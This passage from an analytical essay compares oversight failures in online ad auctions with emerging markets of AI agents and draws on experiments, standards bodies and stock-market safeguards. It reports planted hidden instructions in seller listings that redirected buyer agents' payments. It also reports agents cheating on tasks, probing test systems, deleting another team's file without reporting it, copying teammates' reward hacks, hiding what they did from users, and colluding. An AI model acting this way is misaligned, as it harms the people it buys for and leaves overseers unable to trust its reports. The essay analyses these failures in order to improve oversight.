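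The governance agent's 2% fee is the smallest of these arrangements but the worst, because the agent earns $800 if the purchase goes ahead and nothing if the agent blocks it. Verification companies that charge per impression have the same conflict of interest.

### Who writes the rules

AdCP competes with AAMP, IAB Tech Lab's set of agent standards. A Tech Lab executive counted thirteen functions that both cover. Competition may improve the standards, but an advertiser that uses both would have two kinds of record to reconcile. Critics cited in Briefly's *Inside the debate over agentic advertising and standards* worry that the new protocols will shift power between platforms, intermediaries and publishers without reducing it. Most of AdCP's founders are ad technology companies.

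IAB Tech Lab has also set up a Programmatic Governance Council to settle arguments about the existing auctions. Its first participants included the agency WPP, the publishers Disney and News Corp, and the ad tech companies Amazon Ads, Magnite and The Trade Desk, according to TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Launches Industry Council to Address Transparency*. The council planned to write a charter and then a governance framework, and to offer clearer guidance on auction transparency within six to twelve months.

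Two of the disputes behind the council concern transaction IDs and duplicate bid requests, according to Digiday's *The Programmatic Governance Council is a bid to reset power dynamics*. Without a shared ID, a buyer may not recognise duplicate requests for one impression, and auditors struggle to match records. If the council could get every intermediary to pass along the same ID, that would also help when AI agents buy through auctions.

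## How far does the ad market's record apply to other economies of AI agents?

AI agents may soon buy and sell many things besides ads. Anyone who expects trouble can point to the ad market as a precedent, with an argument that runs as follows:

1. Oversight failed in advertising because the market was fast, handled huge volumes, passed decisions through several layers of agents, and left the records in private hands.
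2. Other economies of AI agents will have the same features.
3. Those economies will therefore be hard to oversee too.

### Were speed and secrecy to blame?

Auction speed explains only part of the failure. PwC's auditors had a year to study completed sales and still matched only 12% of the impressions, because the records were hard to obtain and compare. The volume of sales did more harm than their speed, because it made each loss too small to be worth pursuing.

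The argument also leaves out market power. Publishers knew about First Look and Last Look but had no good alternative to Google's ad server. A market of AI agents could be just as fast but much easier to correct if its users could switch to a competitor.

Nor did oversight fail completely. Spending on made-for-advertising sites fell sharply once advertisers obtained records of individual impressions and looked at them.

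### Will other agent markets be as fast and as opaque?

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect AI agents to trade at speeds and on a scale that people can't directly supervise. They call the result a "sandbox economy" and classify such economies by whether somebody designed them and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the human economy. Unless people change course, they expect a vast and highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident. No single company or government can prevent this, because permeability depends on everybody's choices.

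They also think that competition could speed up negotiation. In one of their examples, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for a payment, then spends the money on its user's other requests. The user can easily check the booking, but would struggle to judge whether the payment was worth the concession, especially if the assistant made hundreds of such trades a day.

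Real agents have so far traded far more slowly. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and let its Claude models trade the employees' belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

One person spending a minute on each deal could have checked them all in about three hours. The average deal was worth roughly ten thousand times as much as an ad impression priced at $2 per thousand, so checking would also have been worthwhile. Anthropic left people out on purpose, and says it doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way.

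Markets for larger purchases therefore need not be too fast or busy to supervise, though their users may choose to make them so. Private records and layers of delegation are more likely to recur. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents lack the systems of identity and registration that human commerce relies on. A seller may not know whom a buying agent acts for, and agents may be able to erase or falsify records of their past behaviour.

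### What would a buyer notice?

An ad is an unusual product. It costs a fraction of a cent, it disappears once somebody has seen it, and the buyer rarely notices when one never ran. Many things agents might buy are easier to check.

| Purchase | Did it arrive? | Was it any good? | Was the price fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad impression | The buyer relies on reports | Only a large experiment can tell | Hard to tell without the other bids |
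| Second-hand snowboard | Obvious | Obvious after a day's use | Requires comparison with similar sales |
| Car repair | Partly visible | The owner may never know whether the car needed it | Hard to tell without a second opinion |

In *Project Deal*, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anybody would spot that mistake, but bad prices were harder to notice. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

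For the same item, sellers with Opus as their agent got $2.68 more on average than those with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

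Anthropic could measure the difference only because it had sold the same things in parallel markets. An ordinary user sees one sale and has nothing to compare it with, like an advertiser that sees only its own bid and bill. The participants were also colleagues trading in a friendly setting, so the difference could be larger among strangers.

Economists call services like car repair credence goods, because the seller knows what the customer needs but the customer may never find out. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested language models in such markets. When agents dealt with each other repeatedly, sellers got away with widespread fraud, because the buyers' agents seemed to respond mostly to prices. Compared with people in human experiments, the agents were much worse at establishing cooperation in one-off deals, but prices were lower and efficiency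 was generally greater. Ads are credence goods too, so the ad market is a better guide to agents that buy repairs or professional advice than to agents that buy snowboards.

### A market with 100 customers and 300 businesses

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from a team based mainly at Microsoft, is the most detailed experiment on a whole market of AI agents. It simulated customers who wanted to order Mexican food or hire a contractor, with 33 customers and 99 businesses in the smaller version and 100 customers and 300 businesses in the larger. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, ask questions and pay, while the businesses' agents answered and made offers.

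An order that met all the customer's requirements was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. If the dishes a customer wants usually cost $10 in total, the right order is worth $20. Accepting a $12 offer for that order leaves the customer $8 better off, and accepting a $9 offer leaves them $11 better off. But if the customer requires outdoor seating and the agent pays $9 to a restaurant without it, the customer loses $9.

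When the agents received a list of the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search on their own, but the stronger models still beat a simple rule of picking the cheapest business that sold the right items.

Lengthening the list of search results from three to a hundred reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed.

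The models also chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. An agent loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, but one that stops at the first acceptable offer will miss better ones. In the example, a restaurant that quickly offers $12 could beat one that offers $9 a moment later. Businesses would then have more reason to speed up their replies than to cut their prices.

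Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat in their descriptions, with invented awards and reviews, scare stories about competitors, and hidden instructions to the buyer's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business. All these models are more than a year old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

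Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to the agents' mistakes rather than conflicts of interest. This is partly a result of the experiment's design, since nobody profits from running the simulated marketplace and each customer's agent works only for the customer. In advertising, intermediaries with their own interests caused much of the harm, so the experiment can't show how agents would cope with a platform that competes against its own users.

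Newer experiments have found that prices in agent markets can end up too high or too low. GPT-4 kept prices high in the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, but the sellers in *Agent Bazaar* (2026) undercut each other until they sold below cost. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers, and found that prices settled at the competitive level less reliably among language models than among people.

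An overseer can't tell from prices and other market results alone whether agents are colluding, according to *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026). *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) argues that overseers need to connect agents' messages, their requests and the state of the market over time. Suppose an agent asks permission to buy $1,000 of a little-known share. The request looks harmless unless the overseer can also see that the agent has been praising the share to other agents and plans to sell as soon as the price rises. Every step of this scheme could pass a check on each purchase, like the one in the advertising protocol AdCP.

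### Who did the harm in advertising?

A more serious objection to the analogy is that people caused most of the documented harm. Google's staff designed Last Look and Bernanke, Zhukov ran Methbot, and Mobilewalla chose to keep data from auctions it had lost. In each case, the software worked as its owner intended. The closest thing to independent misbehaviour is bidding software that learns to bid low, which researchers have shown in ad auctions only in simulations. On this view, the ad market provides evidence about companies that use opacity against their customers, but little about AI.

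One reply is that the advertiser loses control whether a criminal arranged for its ads to run on blank pages or its own software put them there by mistake. In both cases it loses the same money and needs the same records to find out.

The record also includes harm that occurred while software was following its instructions. Advertisers set their software to buy cheap viewable impressions, and it bought them on made-for-advertising sites. Hadfield and Koh compare this kind of problem to an incomplete contract, since no instruction can cover every case. They add that with agents built on language models, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

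The reply works well for detecting harm but much less well for remedies. When people are responsible, a court can read their emails, fine their company and remove its reason to cheat. Much of what is known about Google's auctions comes from what its employees wrote to each other. A fine can deter the people who built or used a piece of software, but not the software itself, and Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds anyone liable for actions they could not have foreseen or prevented.

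The reply also includes the concession that we can't use the ad market to estimate how often AI agents will break their owners' rules. A general agent can write messages, run programs and open accounts, so it has many more ways to finish a task improperly than bidding software, which can do little except submit bids.

### How often do agents cheat?

Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Neon and Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

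Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A purchasing agent could similarly stay within its budget by cancelling another department's order. Even at a rate of 0.8%, agents would cheat in 8,000 of a million tasks, though everyday purchases may give them less reason to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios.

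Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of attempts. The strictest instructions, which listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the rate to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. Some cheating also shifted from looking up answers online to probing the test's own systems, which hacking tasks probably encourage more than shopping would.

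Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

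If an overseer told a group of AI agents about cheating it had caught, some of them might copy it, so it would be safer to keep such reports in a record that only people can read. Advertising offers no parallel to this risk, since publicity about made-for-advertising sites led advertisers to avoid them.

An advertiser can't ask bidding software why it bid $6 for an impression, but it can ask a general agent why it chose a supplier. This advantage helps only if the agent answers honestly. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and also deceived somebody or hid what it had done. The catalogue doesn't count the tasks that went well, so it can't show how often this happens. But it shows that owners need records the agent can't edit, as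 well as the agent's own account.

### What do stock markets have that ad markets lack?

Stock markets are also fast and largely automated, and they have had a worse accident than anything in advertising. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes, according to Hadfield and Koh, before prices largely recovered. Tomašev and colleagues describe trading algorithms as the trigger, while Hadfield and Koh write only that the algorithms probably made the crash worse.

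| | Stock markets | Open-web ad auctions | Markets of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind a trade? | Licensed brokers know their customers | Sellers describe themselves in public files | No general system yet |
| Is there a shared record? | Yes, the Consolidated Audit Trail in the US | No | No |
| Who can stop trading? | Exchanges, under rules set in advance | Each buyer or seller, for itself | Depends on the platform |

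After the crash, investigators took almost five months to reconstruct what happened from separate records. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks each order for shares or options from the broker to the final trade, so regulators no longer have to match different companies' logs the way PwC did.

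The Consolidated Audit Trail took more than a decade to build, and people still disagree about who should run it. In *SEC Eyes Direct Control of Consolidated Audit Trail*, Lyudvig (2026) reports that the industry body SIFMA and the brokers' regulator FINRA had called for changes to its funding and oversight. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the SEC proposed in November 2026 to take it over from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Funding would come from Congress instead of the industry.

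Randall (2026) explains in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the SEC's plan should cut costs and end the divided management. But the campaign group Better Markets wants the SEC to secure funding before it takes control, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). The concern is sensible because a budget dispute could leave a regulator that depends on yearly funding unable to monitor the market.

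Trading halts are simpler. If the S&P 500 index of large US companies falls 7% in a day, exchanges normally stop all share trading for 15 minutes. They did so four times in March 2020. This gave people time to understand the news and check their software, although nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the pauses. Halts also prevent investors from selling when they urgently need to.

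### Which of these could agent markets copy?

Identification is probably the easiest measure to copy. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose linking each agent to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The link could stay private unless somebody needed it for legal action. Without such a link, dishonest sellers can easily start again under a new name. In *Agent Bazaar*, a single agent ran many fraudulent sellers at once and gave each a different description.

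*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace unregistered agents. An investigator places a marker, which is a distinctive word or idea, in text the agent will read, and the company supplying the model searches its records for that marker. Simple markers worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to remove them, and subtler ones survived paraphrasing. But the method depends on the supplier's records, so it may not trace an agent that someone runs with an open model on a private computer.

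*The Agent Economy* (2026) instead proposes agents with their own digital wallets and identities, independent of any human operator. Such an agent could build a reputation, but a cheated customer might have nobody to sue. Hadfield and Koh consider giving agents legal personhood, as companies have, and note that courts would then need a way to seize the agents' assets.

A shared audit trail is harder to copy, because a share in a company is the same on every exchange, while agents may negotiate a different contract for every sale. Still, a basic record could cover who acted for whom, what they agreed, who approved it and how much was paid. Payment companies could keep part of it, since most deals end in a payment. But a full record of what someone's agent bought would reveal at least as much about them as the bid requests that Mobilewalla collected, so access would need strict limits.

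An advertiser or shopper doesn't have to wait for any of this. Chan and colleagues note that agent IDs are useful only if other people recognise them, but that an oversight layer, which lets a person step in before the agent acts, and a rollback, which undoes an action afterwards, help even if few people adopt them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a follow-up by Tomašev and others to their work on agent economies, includes monitoring, permissions and rollback among nine requirements for safe delegation. According to *AESP* (2026), which proposes a system for safe delegation, the earlier paper left open how to put the requirements into practice. Rollback can cancel a hotel booking that an agent made by mistake, if the hotel agrees, but it can't undo an ad that people have already seen.

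Trading halts would suit agent markets that have a common price, such as a market for computing power. Most goods have no index that could trigger a pause, so a better trigger might be a fault in the model that the agents run on. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent in many companies could make the same mistake at the same time, and that these errors would not cancel out. A platform could suspend only the agents running the faulty model. This would also cut off some agents that were working properly, including some that were buying things people urgently needed, so their owners would need another way to place those orders.
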